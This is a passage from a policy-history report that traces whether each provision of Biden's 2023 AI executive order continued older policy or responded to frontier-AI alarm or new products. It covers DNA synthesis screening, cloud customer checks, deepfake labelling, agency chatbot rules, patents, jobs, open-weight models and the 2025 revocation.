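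The evidence is a little weaker for reports on computing clusters. Alstott had proposed such reports as a safety measure, and the threshold matches the size of machine needed to train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations in a month. But a government might also want a list of the country's largest data centres to plan electricity supplies, protect them from sabotage or compare American capacity with China's. These motives existed before ChatGPT, though no known earlier proposal for compulsory reports came from them. The cluster reports still count as frontier-driven, with moderate evidence. A Commerce or Energy Department plan from before December 2022 to register large AI data centres would change that verdict, but not the one on developers' reports.

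## Biosecurity and cloud-customer rules: older security policies extended to AI

Section 4 of the order also covered custom-made DNA and rented computing power, both of which a dangerous customer could buy remotely. Federal officials were already working on ways to check the buyers of both before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Biden built on that work, but he gave AI as a reason for it and added new duties, so the old and new parts should be judged separately.

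### How sellers screen orders for DNA

Biologists often buy genetic material from companies that make it to order. The customer sends a sequence of letters, each standing for a nucleotide (a unit of DNA or RNA), and the company delivers the molecule. Nearly all of this trade is for ordinary research, but the worry is that somebody could use it to obtain part of a dangerous pathogen without a natural sample.

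In its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023), the Department of Health and Human Services recommends these steps:

1. The seller verifies the identity of every customer.
2. Software compares each stretch of the order with a library of known sequences and finds the closest match. If that match belongs to a pathogen or toxin under federal control, and not to a harmless organism as well, the order contains a "sequence of concern".
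3. The seller then checks that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Useful evidence includes an employer, a research plan, past publications or the name of a biosafety officer.
4. If doubts remain, the seller refuses the order and contacts the FBI.
5. The seller keeps records of such orders for at least three years.

Looking only for the closest match reduces false alarms, because dangerous and harmless organisms share many sequences. The software must also check which proteins the DNA could produce. A cell reads nucleotides in groups of three and can start at any of three positions in either direction, so the software checks six possible readings.

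None of this was compulsory, but the *Frequently Asked Questions* from ASPR, the health department's office for preparedness and response, reported that the "vast majority" of companies were already screening sequences and customers in a similar way. Any new federal requirement would therefore mainly affect the minority that were not.

### Federal guidance from 2010 to 2023

The Institute for Progress' *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* traces the policy to a federal biosecurity advisory board that recommended building screening systems. Companies set up the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 to apply a common protocol. In 2010 the government published its first guidance, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, which aimed to stop people with "ill intent" from obtaining material from officially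 listed pathogens and toxins.

The technology had changed by 2020, and that August the Department of Health and Human Services asked the public how to revise the guidance. It published a draft on 29 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release. The original guidance had concentrated on listed agents. According to ASPR's *Frequently Asked Questions* on the draft, officials now also wanted to limit the creation of new pathogens from sequences found in unregulated organisms.

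The final version came out on 13 October 2023, exactly 13 years after the original and 17 days before Biden signed the order. It covers RNA as well as DNA, and the machines laboratories use to make their own. Under it, sellers should screen any sequence of at least 200 nucleotides, and lower that threshold to 50 within three years. Jeff Alstott of RAND had suggested the same figure of 50 to senators a few weeks earlier, when the government was about to publish something close to what he recommended.

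The Department of Health and Human Services attributed these changes to advances in biology. It never mentioned AI, even when it discussed harmful proteins with sequences unlike any known one and suggested using predictive software to spot them. If the department had been preoccupied with AI, it would surely have brought it up there.

Two White House documents from the autumn of 2022 are further evidence that the policy was old. On 12 September Biden signed an order on biotechnology, *Executive Order 14081* (2022), which made managing biological risks a "cornerstone" of federal research. The order mentioned AI as a way to "unlock the power of biological data" and listed the malicious misuse of such data as a risk, but did not connect AI to that risk.

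The second document, the White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022), is more specific. Published that October, it promised to "enhance screening" of synthesis orders and improve the reporting of suspicious ones. It named five lead agencies, including the Commerce Department and OSTP. A year later Biden directed OSTP to write a screening framework and Commerce to develop technical standards for it.

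That is very strong evidence that the government already intended to strengthen screening before the alarm of 2023. The main reason given in the document was COVID-19, which had killed more than a million Americans, but terrorists and hostile states were also a concern.

### What Biden added

In section 4.4(b) of the order, Biden gave OSTP 180 days to establish a framework encouraging sellers to screen their orders, "incorporating, as appropriate, existing United States Government guidance". His stated reason, in the same subsection, was that the risk of misuse "could be substantially increased by AI's capabilities in this area" (Federal Register).

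| Task in section 4.4(b) | Closest earlier work | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Screening framework | Health department guidance, 2010 onwards | Continuing identification of risky sequences; standard ways to verify screening |
| Condition on research funding | None found | Researchers with federal grants must buy from sellers that follow the framework |
| Technical standards from NIST | Advice on methods in the same guidance | Specifications and ways to assess whether a seller meets them |
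| Stress tests of screening | Advice that sellers test their own systems | Evaluations designed by Homeland Security, with yearly reports to the White House |

The funding condition mattered most because Biden could not simply order private firms to screen their customers. But the government pays for much of the country's biological research and can attach conditions to its grants, so a seller that refused to screen would lose its federally funded customers.

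Before Biden ordered the stress tests, the Department of Health and Human Services' *Companion Guide to Assist in Implementing the Recommendations of the Screening Framework* (2023) had recommended that sellers voluntarily test their own screening. Biden told the Department of Homeland Security to develop a framework for structured tests and report on the results every year. These tests resemble red-teaming, but they target a company's order screening rather than an AI model.

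OSTP published its framework on 29 April 2024, the first working day after the deadline. Its announcement, *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), credited the health department's guidance and called screening a way to reduce "misuse of AI-enabled biotechnologies".

Agencies were supposed to apply the funding condition within another 180 days, by 26 October. That September, OSTP gave researchers and their institutions until April 2025 to comply. It also let sellers skip the legitimacy check for sequences that came from listed agents but posed no known danger. A responsible person at each company had to sign a statement that the company followed the framework, renew the statement every January, and warn customers if the company stopped complying.

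The Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* said that, from 26 April 2025, sellers would have to take six actions to serve federally funded customers. Trump had revoked Biden's order by then, but the OSTP screening framework remained in place because it was a separate document. On 5 May he ordered agencies to revise or replace it. In September 2026, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* still said that a new version was coming.

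The screening provisions extended an older policy. The evidence for that policy is very strong, and there is also strong evidence that AI was a reason for the additions, since both Biden and OSTP cited it. But AI was probably not the only reason, because the biodefence strategy had already called for better screening and a funding condition was an obvious way to get it.

### What officials had seen by October 2023

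The evidence in 2023 that chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon was thin, but some of it reached the White House directly.

Bloomberg's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (Griffin, 2024) reports that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, briefed White House officials in the spring of 2023. He had been testing Anthropic's chatbot for the company, and he brought a small box of test tubes holding ingredients that a chatbot had suggested and that might have started a pandemic if correctly assembled. The visit is strong evidence that White House officials had AI-aided biological weapons in mind while the order was being prepared, though it does not show who wrote section 4.4.

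In June 2023, Soice, Rocha and colleagues described a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Can Large Language Models Democratize Access to Dual-Use Biotechnology?* Students without scientific training had an hour to find out whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four possible pathogens and described in general terms how somebody might obtain them. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show how much the chatbots added. It also did not test whether the students could do the laboratory work.

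Anthropic's study was more thorough but mostly secret. The company said its experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told senators in July that AI tools could supply some of the specialist knowledge missing from textbooks and search results, though incompletely and unreliably. He thought they might supply all of it within two or three years. Amodei had access to results that outsiders could not check, and his company would gain from a reputation for taking safety seriously.

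On 16 October, two weeks before the signing, RAND published interim findings from its own experiment. It reported that language models had not produced explicit instructions for a biological weapon but could offer guidance useful in planning an attack.

Specialists were writing much more about the subject by then. The Center for Health Security's *Resources on Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists a July 2023 report called *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* and an October report on the "convergence" of AI and the life sciences.

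Before 2023, some experts and officials had already considered the danger that AI could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018, warned in its final report of 2021 that AI might help someone engineer a deadlier pathogen. In March 2022 Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues published *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*, in which they reversed the goal of software designed to avoid toxic drugs. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it predicted would be toxic, including a known nerve agent. The researchers made none of the molecules. Neither the report nor the paper set up a federal programme to deal with the danger.

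### The studies Biden ordered

Biden commissioned two assessments of AI and weapons in section 4.4(a). Homeland Security had 180 days to study chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and to recommend ways to oversee the training, release and use of dangerous models. The Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, for a longer study of biological threats.

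Homeland Security finished its report in April 2024. The department warned that AI could make such weapons accessible to more people, and that known gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security would increase that risk. It also described, as Biden had asked, how AI could help detect and prevent attacks.

The National Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. Their committee considered specialised biological models as well as chatbots. It found that the biological models could already design relatively simple things, such as toxins, but that no available tool could design an entirely new virus. The committee thought too little suitable data existed to train one that could. It also pointed out that someone would still have to make the designed toxin or virus in a laboratory and get it to work before it could be used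 as a weapon.

Part of that assessment was soon out of date. In September 2025, six months after the committee's report, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI models to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked. They were variations on a well-studied virus that does not infect people, so the result was far from a human pathogen.

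The Academies had published a study of synthetic biology and weapons in 2018, also for the Defense Department, so Biden was reusing a familiar arrangement. But the subject was new, and a general study of biotechnology does not explain why Homeland Security had to consider rules for training and releasing AI models. The two assessments are best classed as frontier-driven, and the evidence for this is strong.

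### What later experiments found

The first controlled experiments provided little support for the alarm. RAND, which had supplied recommendations for the order, published its full results in January 2024, three months after the order was issued. Small teams had up to seven weeks to plan a fictional biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a language model as well. Expert judges found no statistically significant difference in how workable the plans were, although many of the order's supporters had feared that language models would make such plans more workable.

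OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, with 100 participants. Half had doctorates in biology and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose some of each group to use GPT-4 as well. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, though a trial of this size could have missed a modest effect.

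Results changed as the models improved. In April 2025 researchers from SecureBio and other organisations published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory problems. Expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44 percent.

The next month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make a weapon. In one of its trials, participants who used the model to plan how to acquire a weapon averaged 63 percent, against 25 percent for those with only the internet. The release came just under two years after Amodei's forecast, which had been for two to three years.

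*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory work, which is harder than planning it. The 153 participants attempted harmless tasks that resembled steps in making a virus. About 5 percent of those with AI models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with nearly 7 percent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the trial could not establish that AI was the reason. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are much more capable.

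Screening also proved vulnerable. In October 2025 Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that sellers' software often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, they worked privately with the software's makers on a fix. The improved systems caught about 97 percent of the redesigned versions most likely to work, though nobody made the toxins to test whether they did. This is the clearest case of AI increasing the risk that section 4.4(b) addressed, and it came two years after Biden had asserted that AI did so.

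Later results can show whether Biden was right to worry, but they can't show where the provisions came from. Officials acted on what they knew in October 2023 from a handful of demonstrations, confidential company tests and a plausible forecast.

### Security reviews of federal data

Section 4.7 covered data the government already held. Agencies publish large amounts of data, including genetic data, and somebody could use it to train a harmful model. Biden gave the council of agencies' chief data officers 270 days to write guidelines for finding data that could help people develop weapons or "autonomous offensive cyber capabilities". Agencies then had 180 days to review everything in their data inventories and deal with the most serious risks.

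The inventories came from the OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019 and requires agencies to make more of their data public. Biden promised to respect that aim, but he was also concerned about data that looks harmless alone and becomes dangerous when combined with other information.

Biden's biotechnology order of September 2022 is an even closer precedent. It gave OSTP 240 days to report on the biological data most useful to the economy, identify risks such as "malicious misuses", and propose a plan to protect the data. That work was under way when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

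The 2023 version covered all federal data and required agencies to consider how someone might use the data "to train AI systems". This policy again counts as "extended", with strong evidence for both the old policy and the new worry. Agencies may never have done the reviews, because even if the council had finished its guidelines on time, they would have been due on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump revoked the order.

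### Biosecurity without the surge

The health department's guidance would have appeared anyway, since officials had drafted it before ChatGPT and published it before the order. Given the biodefence strategy, some stronger screening policy would probably have followed, perhaps in 2024 or 2025. Trump's decision in 2025 to revise or replace the framework rather than abolish it also suggests that support for screening did not depend on Biden's worries about AI.

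The funding condition is less certain. A White House still focused mainly on COVID-19 might have imposed it, but might equally have issued more voluntary advice. The reports on AI and weapons would probably have come later, if at all. It is hard to see why anyone would have ordered a search of every federal dataset for material that could train a dangerous model.

### Trump's order on cloud customers

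The cloud provisions, sections 4.2(c) to (e), build on Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. That order covered "infrastructure as a service", in which a company rents out processing power and storage and the customer decides what software to run. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are among the largest American providers.

Foreign hackers use such services because they can rent an American server, attack from it and move to another before investigators catch up. In the order, Trump gave the Commerce Department 180 days to propose rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep records about them. Banks have similar "know your customer" duties. Commerce could also restrict access for particular foreign customers, or for customers in countries that many attacks came from.

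Trump in turn relied on a national emergency that President Barack Obama had declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks. He also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control certain foreign transactions during such an emergency.

Commerce missed the July 2021 deadline. On 24 September it published an advance notice asking the public how to write the rule, and received 21 comments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) summarises them, and its summary does not mention AI. Some supporters wanted the rule to cover as many services as possible. Critics said that competent hackers would get round an identity check and that honest customers might move to foreign providers.

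The government was still planning the rule two years later. The July 2023 plan for carrying out Biden's National Cybersecurity Strategy, in an extract reproduced by the Cyber Policy Portal, directs Commerce to propose a rule to implement Trump's order. Although alarm about AI was well under way by then, the description of this task concerns only malicious cyber activity.

### Reports on foreign training runs

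Biden did not need to order identity checks on providers' own foreign customers, because Trump had done so. He added two things in 2023.

The first, in section 4.2(c), would require a provider to tell Commerce whenever a foreign customer used its machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify at least the customer and the training run. Until Commerce set its own conditions, a model counted only if it met both the general training threshold and the cluster threshold, which were separate triggers for American companies.

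The second addition concerned foreign resellers, companies abroad that buy American cloud services and rent them to others. Section 4.2(d) required providers to make their resellers verify foreign customers, and section 4.2(c) required resellers to pass on reports of large training runs. Section 4.2(e) let Commerce use the president's emergency powers to carry out these requirements.

Commerce published the proposed rule on 29 January 2024, one day after the deadline, which had fallen on a Sunday. It combined Trump's identity checks and Biden's additions in a single text. Suppose a company in Singapore wanted to rent thousands of chips in Ohio to train a very large model. Under the proposal:

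- The provider would record the company's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses.
- It would verify who the company was, and who owned at least a quarter of it or had substantial control over it.
- If it knew, or had good reason to believe, that the training could produce a model covered by the rule, it would report the transaction to Commerce.
- If the Singapore company bought the service through a local reseller, the reseller would have to do the checking and the provider would have to make sure that it did.

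The Bureau of Industry and Security decided not to require national identity numbers after commenters persuaded it that the requirement would be too burdensome. Providers would have had a year after the final rule to comply.

The bureau's proposal defined the models broadly, covering both frontier risks and more familiar abuses. A model could qualify if it had the technical features of a dual-use foundation model, or other "technical parameters of concern", and could assist with activities such as finding software flaws, tricking people into giving up passwords or spreading disinformation. The bureau left the exact technical limits for later.

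### Which cloud rules were old

The docket number suggests that the 2024 proposal continued work begun under Trump's order. Commerce asked people to send comments to docket DOC-2021-0007, which it had opened for that order. *Commerce Dept. proposes rule establishing parameters to verify foreign customers* (Friedman, 2024), a trade-press report, called the rule "long-awaited". The law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) told its clients that the rule stemmed from Trump's order.

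The identity checks predated the alarm of 2023, and the evidence for this is as strong as it is for the government's rules on its own AI. The extension of the checks to resellers is less clearly inherited. Section 4.2(d) does not mention AI, and Trump's checks had an obvious gap, since a hacker could rent from a reseller instead. Officials might well have closed that gap without ChatGPT.

The training reports were new. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) linked the proposal to "frontier AI models", and the computing thresholds are the ones Biden used for American developers. Biden had to describe the danger in terms of cyberattacks because he was relying on an emergency declared over cyberattacks, so his wording doesn't prove that hacking was his only concern.

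Rivalry with China could also explain the reports on foreign cloud customers. The chip controls of October 2022 stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them in someone else's data centre. When Commerce tightened the controls in October 2023, two weeks before Biden signed the order, it said it was worried about such rentals and asked for comments. Officials could have wanted to know which foreigners were training large models on American machines even if they weren't worried about rogue AI.

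The verdict for section 4.2(c) is therefore "extended", with strong evidence for the older policy and moderate evidence that fear of frontier AI explains the addition. Without the surge of alarm in 2023, Commerce would probably still have proposed identity checks, perhaps in late 2023 or 2024, because the cybersecurity plan called for them. Some rule on renting chips to Chinese companies would probably have followed too, but it might not have required a report on every foreign training run above 10²⁶ operations.

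Comments on the proposed rule closed on 29 April 2024. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final version since. Revoking Biden's order removed the basis for the AI reports but left Trump's 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still finalize the identity-check requirement.

In May 2025 Commerce announced it would rescind another Biden measure, the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have limited exports of advanced chips worldwide. The National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* observed that once the rule was gone, no American export control would restrict providing cloud computing. In January 2026 a new rule brought back customer checks as a condition for selling certain chips to China. The company receiving the chips must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised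 people from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026).

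## Provisions prompted by generative AI products

Several parts of the order that were new in 2023 dealt with fake pictures, chatbots in government offices, copyright and jobs. They had little to do with weapons or with software escaping human control, so they fit neither old policy nor fear of catastrophe. Anyone who sorts the order into only those two groups will probably count them as signs of the alarm only because they came after ChatGPT.

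A provision that responded to existing products would still have been useful if AI had stopped improving on the day Biden signed the order. Labels for AI content pass this test, because people could already clone a voice with the products on sale. Reports on planned training runs would have lost most of their purpose. The test works less well for the provisions on jobs, and hardly at all for those on models whose weights anyone can download.

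### Fake pictures and cloned voices

In section 4.5, Biden gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on ways to authenticate content, label and detect AI-generated material, and stop generative AI from producing sexual images of children or fake intimate images of real people. Commerce then had 180 days to write guidance. The Office of Management and Budget had another 180 days to tell agencies how to label and authenticate their own published content.

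Biden wanted AI-generated content to be labeled because of the fakes he had seen. According to Boak and O'Brien, he also wanted to protect older Americans from callers who imitate a relative's voice.

Congress had been worrying about such fakes for years. In December 2019 it asked the intelligence agencies to report on "machine-manipulated media", a provision now in the U.S. Code. A year later it passed both the Identifying Outputs of Generative Adversarial Networks Act and a defence act that required studies of the threat, according to The Hill's *Congress's deepening interest in deepfakes*. The first act is named after a method in which one neural network makes fakes and a second tries to spot them, until the second can no longer tell them from real examples.

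The second law is the closest predecessor of section 4.5. The Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) says the law directed NIST to support research on measurements and standards for examining the output of these networks "or other technologies that synthesize or manipulate content". NIST later wrote the report that Biden requested.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, had also run two programmes on detecting fakes. One looked for semantic errors, such as mismatched earrings on a generated face. DARPA requested $18 million for that programme for the 2024 fiscal year, $4 million less than it had received the year before, so the work was not a response to the alarm of 2023.

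Technology and media companies were working on ways to prove that a picture is genuine. Adobe started one project in 2019, and Microsoft and the BBC led another, according to PetaPixel's *The First Standard to Assure a Photo's Authenticity Has Been Created* (2022). The two efforts came together in a coalition called C2PA in February 2021. On 26 January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT's release, C2PA (2022) published a standard for attaching a tamper-evident record to a file, showing who made the file and how it was changed. In its announcement, C2PA named deepfakes as a reason for the standard.

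The products of 2022 and 2023 made fakes easier to make. In a joint paper on deepfakes with the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, the National Security Agency said the tools were "not new, but the ease and scale" of their use were.

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) was the main result. It describes two ways to record where content came from. A watermark hides information in the content, such as through slight changes to pixels or word choices, while metadata accompanies the file. Using both could help because a robust watermark is likely to survive when a website strips the metadata. Neither shows that a picture isn't misleading, because a genuine photograph can mislead when presented out of context. NIST also warned that most of the techniques might be years away from widespread use on mobile devices.

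The report came out in November 2024, almost five months after Commerce was due to submit it to the White House. Even if Commerce had met both of its deadlines, OMB's instructions on labelling official content would not have been due until June 2025, five months after Trump revoked the order.

According to Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*, the AI Safety Institute announced the report and had asked in October for ideas for further research on the subject. The institute's involvement doesn't show that Biden included the provision because of frontier risk, since the institute did not exist when he signed the order. The harms NIST lists are fraud, sexual abuse imagery and threats to the integrity of information, which it describes as "pre-existing harms" that synthetic content can make worse.

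The July commitments are no better evidence of a link. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists watermarks alongside security tests and the protection of model weights, but companies can make several promises on the same day for different reasons.

The work on authentication and detection is "extended", with strong evidence that the policy already existed and that new products prompted its expansion. The clause on sexual images is "product-driven", also with strong evidence. The plan to label the government's own content is probably product-driven too, but the evidence is only moderate, because governments already had a reason to label official content before ChatGPT. In March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, somebody posted a fake video of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his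 soldiers to surrender.

### Chatbots in government offices

Section 10.1(f) begins with its own explanation. "As generative AI products become widely available and common in online platforms", Biden wrote, agencies should not impose broad bans on them. He was reacting to the bans as much as to the chatbots. FedScoop's *How risky is ChatGPT?*, a survey based on agencies' replies and public records, describes several from 2023:

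| Agency | Date in 2023 | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | May | No use of generative AI during a review of legal, privacy and security concerns |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | June | Public chatbots blocked on the agency's devices, with exceptions for research and non-sensitive uses |
| Agriculture Department | October | No official use, after officials rated ChatGPT's risk "high" in March |

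The Energy Department and the Social Security Administration had also issued temporary blocks. Other agencies were less strict. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, conditionally approved four products, including ChatGPT, for use with public information.

The reasons were ordinary concerns about data security. GSA, which handles buildings and purchasing for other agencies, feared that staff would type government data into a chatbot, that the developer would train a model on it, and that the model would later reveal it to someone else. The EPA's memo, quoted by Federal News Network, mentioned data breaches, identity theft, financial fraud and the release of privileged information.

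Biden told agencies to restrict particular services on the basis of risk assessments, and to give staff secure tools at least for experiments and routine, low-risk tasks. He also gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees the civil service, 180 days to write guidance for federal workers. OPM published it on 29 April 2024, with example uses such as summarising notes and drafting text. OPM still told employees to consult their own agency's policy, so the guidance did not lift any ban.

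FedScoop's *OPM issues generative AI guidance, competency model for AI roles* reports that OPM also released a policy on classifying AI jobs, which the AI in Government Act of 2020 required. The agency was catching up on that earlier requirement while it responded to the 2023 order.

In mid-2023 GSA was blocking chatbots on its own network. The order later gave it 90 days to create a way to prioritise generative AI in FedRAMP, the programme that checks the security of cloud services before agencies use them. GSA released a draft in early 2024, received more than 200 comments, and published the final version on 27 June. Its *Making access to AI a priority* (2024) said that up to 12 AI services would be prioritised at first, though each would still face the normal checks.

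Section 10.1(f) is the order's clearest example of a provision prompted by generative AI products rather than by warnings about AI. It encourages civil servants to use the technology, which people who feared it are unlikely to have asked for. FedRAMP predated the order, but no earlier federal policy on chatbots is known.

### Inventors and authors

Biden's instructions on patents and copyright stand next to each other in section 5.2(c), but they have different origins.

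The order gave the US Patent and Trademark Office 120 days to explain who counts as the inventor when someone uses AI. The office had asked the public about this in August 2019 and reported on the answers in October 2020, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating Inventorship for AI-Assisted Inventions*. It discussed the question again at a meeting in June 2022.

In August 2022 a federal appeals court ruled in *Thaler v. Vidal* that AI software could not be an inventor. But as Mayer Brown (2024) points out, the judges expressly left open whether a person can patent something invented with AI's help. The US Patent and Trademark Office asked for comments on AI inventorship in February 2023 and received 69.

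USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024) appeared on 13 February, two weeks before its deadline. The office states in the notice that it issued the guidance "pursuant to" the order, but it had already been working on the question for four years, and the court had made an answer more pressing before ChatGPT existed. The evidence is strong that the patent provision is "inherited". ChatGPT may have sped it up, and probably accounts for the words "including generative AI".

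Biden told the head of the USPTO to consult the Copyright Office and then recommend executive actions on copyright, covering both the protection of works made with AI and the use of copyrighted works to train AI. The Copyright Office belongs to the Library of Congress, so he did not give it instructions.

The timing depended on a "forthcoming AI study" that the Copyright Office had opened on 30 August 2023, two months before the order. The office's *Copyright Office Issues Notice of Inquiry on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2023) said the study would cover issues raised by "recent advances in generative AI". Davis Wright Tremaine's *An Opportunity to Chime In on Generative AI* (2023) reports that the formal notice also cited the widespread adoption of tools that produce text, images, video and audio.

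The Copyright Office had already dealt with AI in February 2022, when it refused to register a picture that Stephen Thaler, the man in the patent case, said his software had made on its own. But that ruling was much narrower than a study of the whole field. Generative AI products prompted the copyright provision, and the evidence for this is strong because the office gave its reason for the study before Biden signed the order.

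The order was revoked before the recommendations were due. They were not required until 180 days after the Copyright Office published its study. The office released the first part, on digital imitations of real people, on 31 July 2024. Even counting from that date, the deadline would have been 27 January 2025, a week after the revocation.

### Jobs

It is harder to say what prompted section 6, on workers. *Biden shocks Big Tech with an executive order* (Jones, 2023) listed worker displacement among the problems that experts and consumers said had arisen "in recent months". But section 6 does not mention generative AI, and much of its content is older.

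Biden asked the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house economists, for a report on AI's effects on the labour market. The council had recently worked on a similar study with the European Commission, which American and European officials had agreed to in September 2021. That study came out on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release, too soon for the chatbot to have prompted it.

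The guidance on pay has even older origins. Biden told the Labor Department to make clear that employers who use AI to monitor staff must "continue to comply" with the Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938. They must pay for all working time, even if the software marks the worker as idle. Employers used software to track warehouse staff and drivers long before they had chatbots.

The other two tasks were more concerned with the future. The Labor Department had to assess whether programmes such as unemployment insurance could cope with "possible future AI-related disruptions", and to write principles for employers covering the risk of job losses as well as surveillance and pay.

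The department issued the pay guidance in April 2024 and a first version of the principles in May. The Council of Economic Advisers published a report on AI and the labour market in July.

"Extended" fits section 6 best. The evidence for the older work is strong, but the evidence for why the additions were made is weak. The plan for displaced workers would be explained either by chatbots that could already do some office work in 2023 or by a belief that much better models were coming. The open letter calling for a pause in AI experiments contains a question about whether people should automate away all the jobs, in the same passage as its question about losing control of civilisation. Unions were also pressing the White House. The surviving record does not show which of these influences mattered most, so separating a reaction to products from a reaction to warnings is mostly guesswork for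 this section.

### Models that anyone can download

Section 4.6 concerns dual-use foundation models whose weights are public. Biden wrote that publishing the weights could do a great deal for innovation but could also create "substantial security risks", for instance if somebody stripped out a model's safeguards. He gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and send him a report with recommendations.

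A company that keeps its weights private can block a user or change how its model behaves. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that resulted, explains what changes after a public release:

- Users can retrain the model for their own purposes, which takes much less skill and computing power than building one. They can also train away its refusals and share the altered version.
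- The developer cannot take the model back, because people who have downloaded it can keep passing it on.
- Users can run it on their own machines. A hospital can therefore keep patients' records private, but nobody can watch for misuse.

No earlier federal policy on public weights is known, so the provision was not carried over from one. Product releases helped raise the issue. Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers in February 2023, and the weights leaked within days. In July it released Llama 2 for anyone to download. Without such releases, officials would have had little reason to ask about public weights that year.

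But Biden asked about them in terms of frontier risk. He limited the study to dual-use foundation models, which he had defined by the risks of weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control, and put it in the section on safety instead of the one on innovation. If the White House had been interested only in Meta's products, it could have ordered a study of competition. Biden also told Commerce to consider the benefits to "research into AI safety", so even the case for openness partly reflects concern about dangerous models.

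The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and the internet, asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report on 30 July.

NTIA judged public models by their "marginal risk", meaning the danger they add to what people can already do with private models and other technology. If a criminal can get the same help from a search engine, releasing the weights adds little danger. The agency considered restricting the weights, monitoring the risks, and simply accepting or promoting openness. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, it chose to monitor the risks and not restrict public weights "at this time".

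The NTIA report recommended that the government collect evidence, if necessary by requiring audits of developers, and measure how long public models take to match the abilities of the best private ones. The government could then restrict access to some models if the evidence became worrying. The press release was more positive in tone, with the title "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation" (NTIA, 2024).

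NTIA admitted that, under the plan, evidence of a dangerous ability might appear only after a developer had built or released a model with it. If the weights were public, that could be too late, since nobody can recall them. NTIA proposed better research and monitoring, which might give some warning but would not solve the problem if a developer released a dangerous model before anyone had tested it properly.

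The mild recommendation is weak evidence of the provision's origin, because a study ordered out of fear can still reach a reassuring conclusion. Section 4.6 is best classed as frontier-driven, on moderate evidence. This classification depends heavily on giving more weight to how Biden framed the question than to the releases that made it topical. Someone who gave more weight to the releases could reasonably call it product-driven, and the public record contains no drafter's account that would prove them wrong.

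## What survived the revocation in 2025

The revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 provides a rough check on the conclusions so far. Agencies should have continued with provisions that rested on a statute or on policy settled before the 2023 alarm, while the next president could drop those that rested on a choice Biden made that year. The outcome was as expected for the government's own use of AI, but not for civil rights or the testing of models.

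### Two orders in four days

Trump revoked the AI order on 20 January 2025 with *Executive Order 14148* (White House, 2025), which is mostly a list of the Biden actions he was cancelling. In its opening paragraph, Trump complains about diversity programmes, open borders and climate policy, and doesn't mention AI. The AI order is 59th on the list, between an order on COVID-19 vaccination and one on sanctions over the West Bank. Trump later put the total at 78 in *Executive Order 14236* (White House, 2025).

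The list was somewhat selective. It includes an order that Biden signed on 16 January but leaves out one on AI data centres that he signed two days earlier. According to Counsel Stack, that order lasted until 23 July 2025, when Trump replaced it with his own order to speed up the building of data centres. The administration may have chosen to keep Biden's order for a while, or it may not have got round to revoking it.

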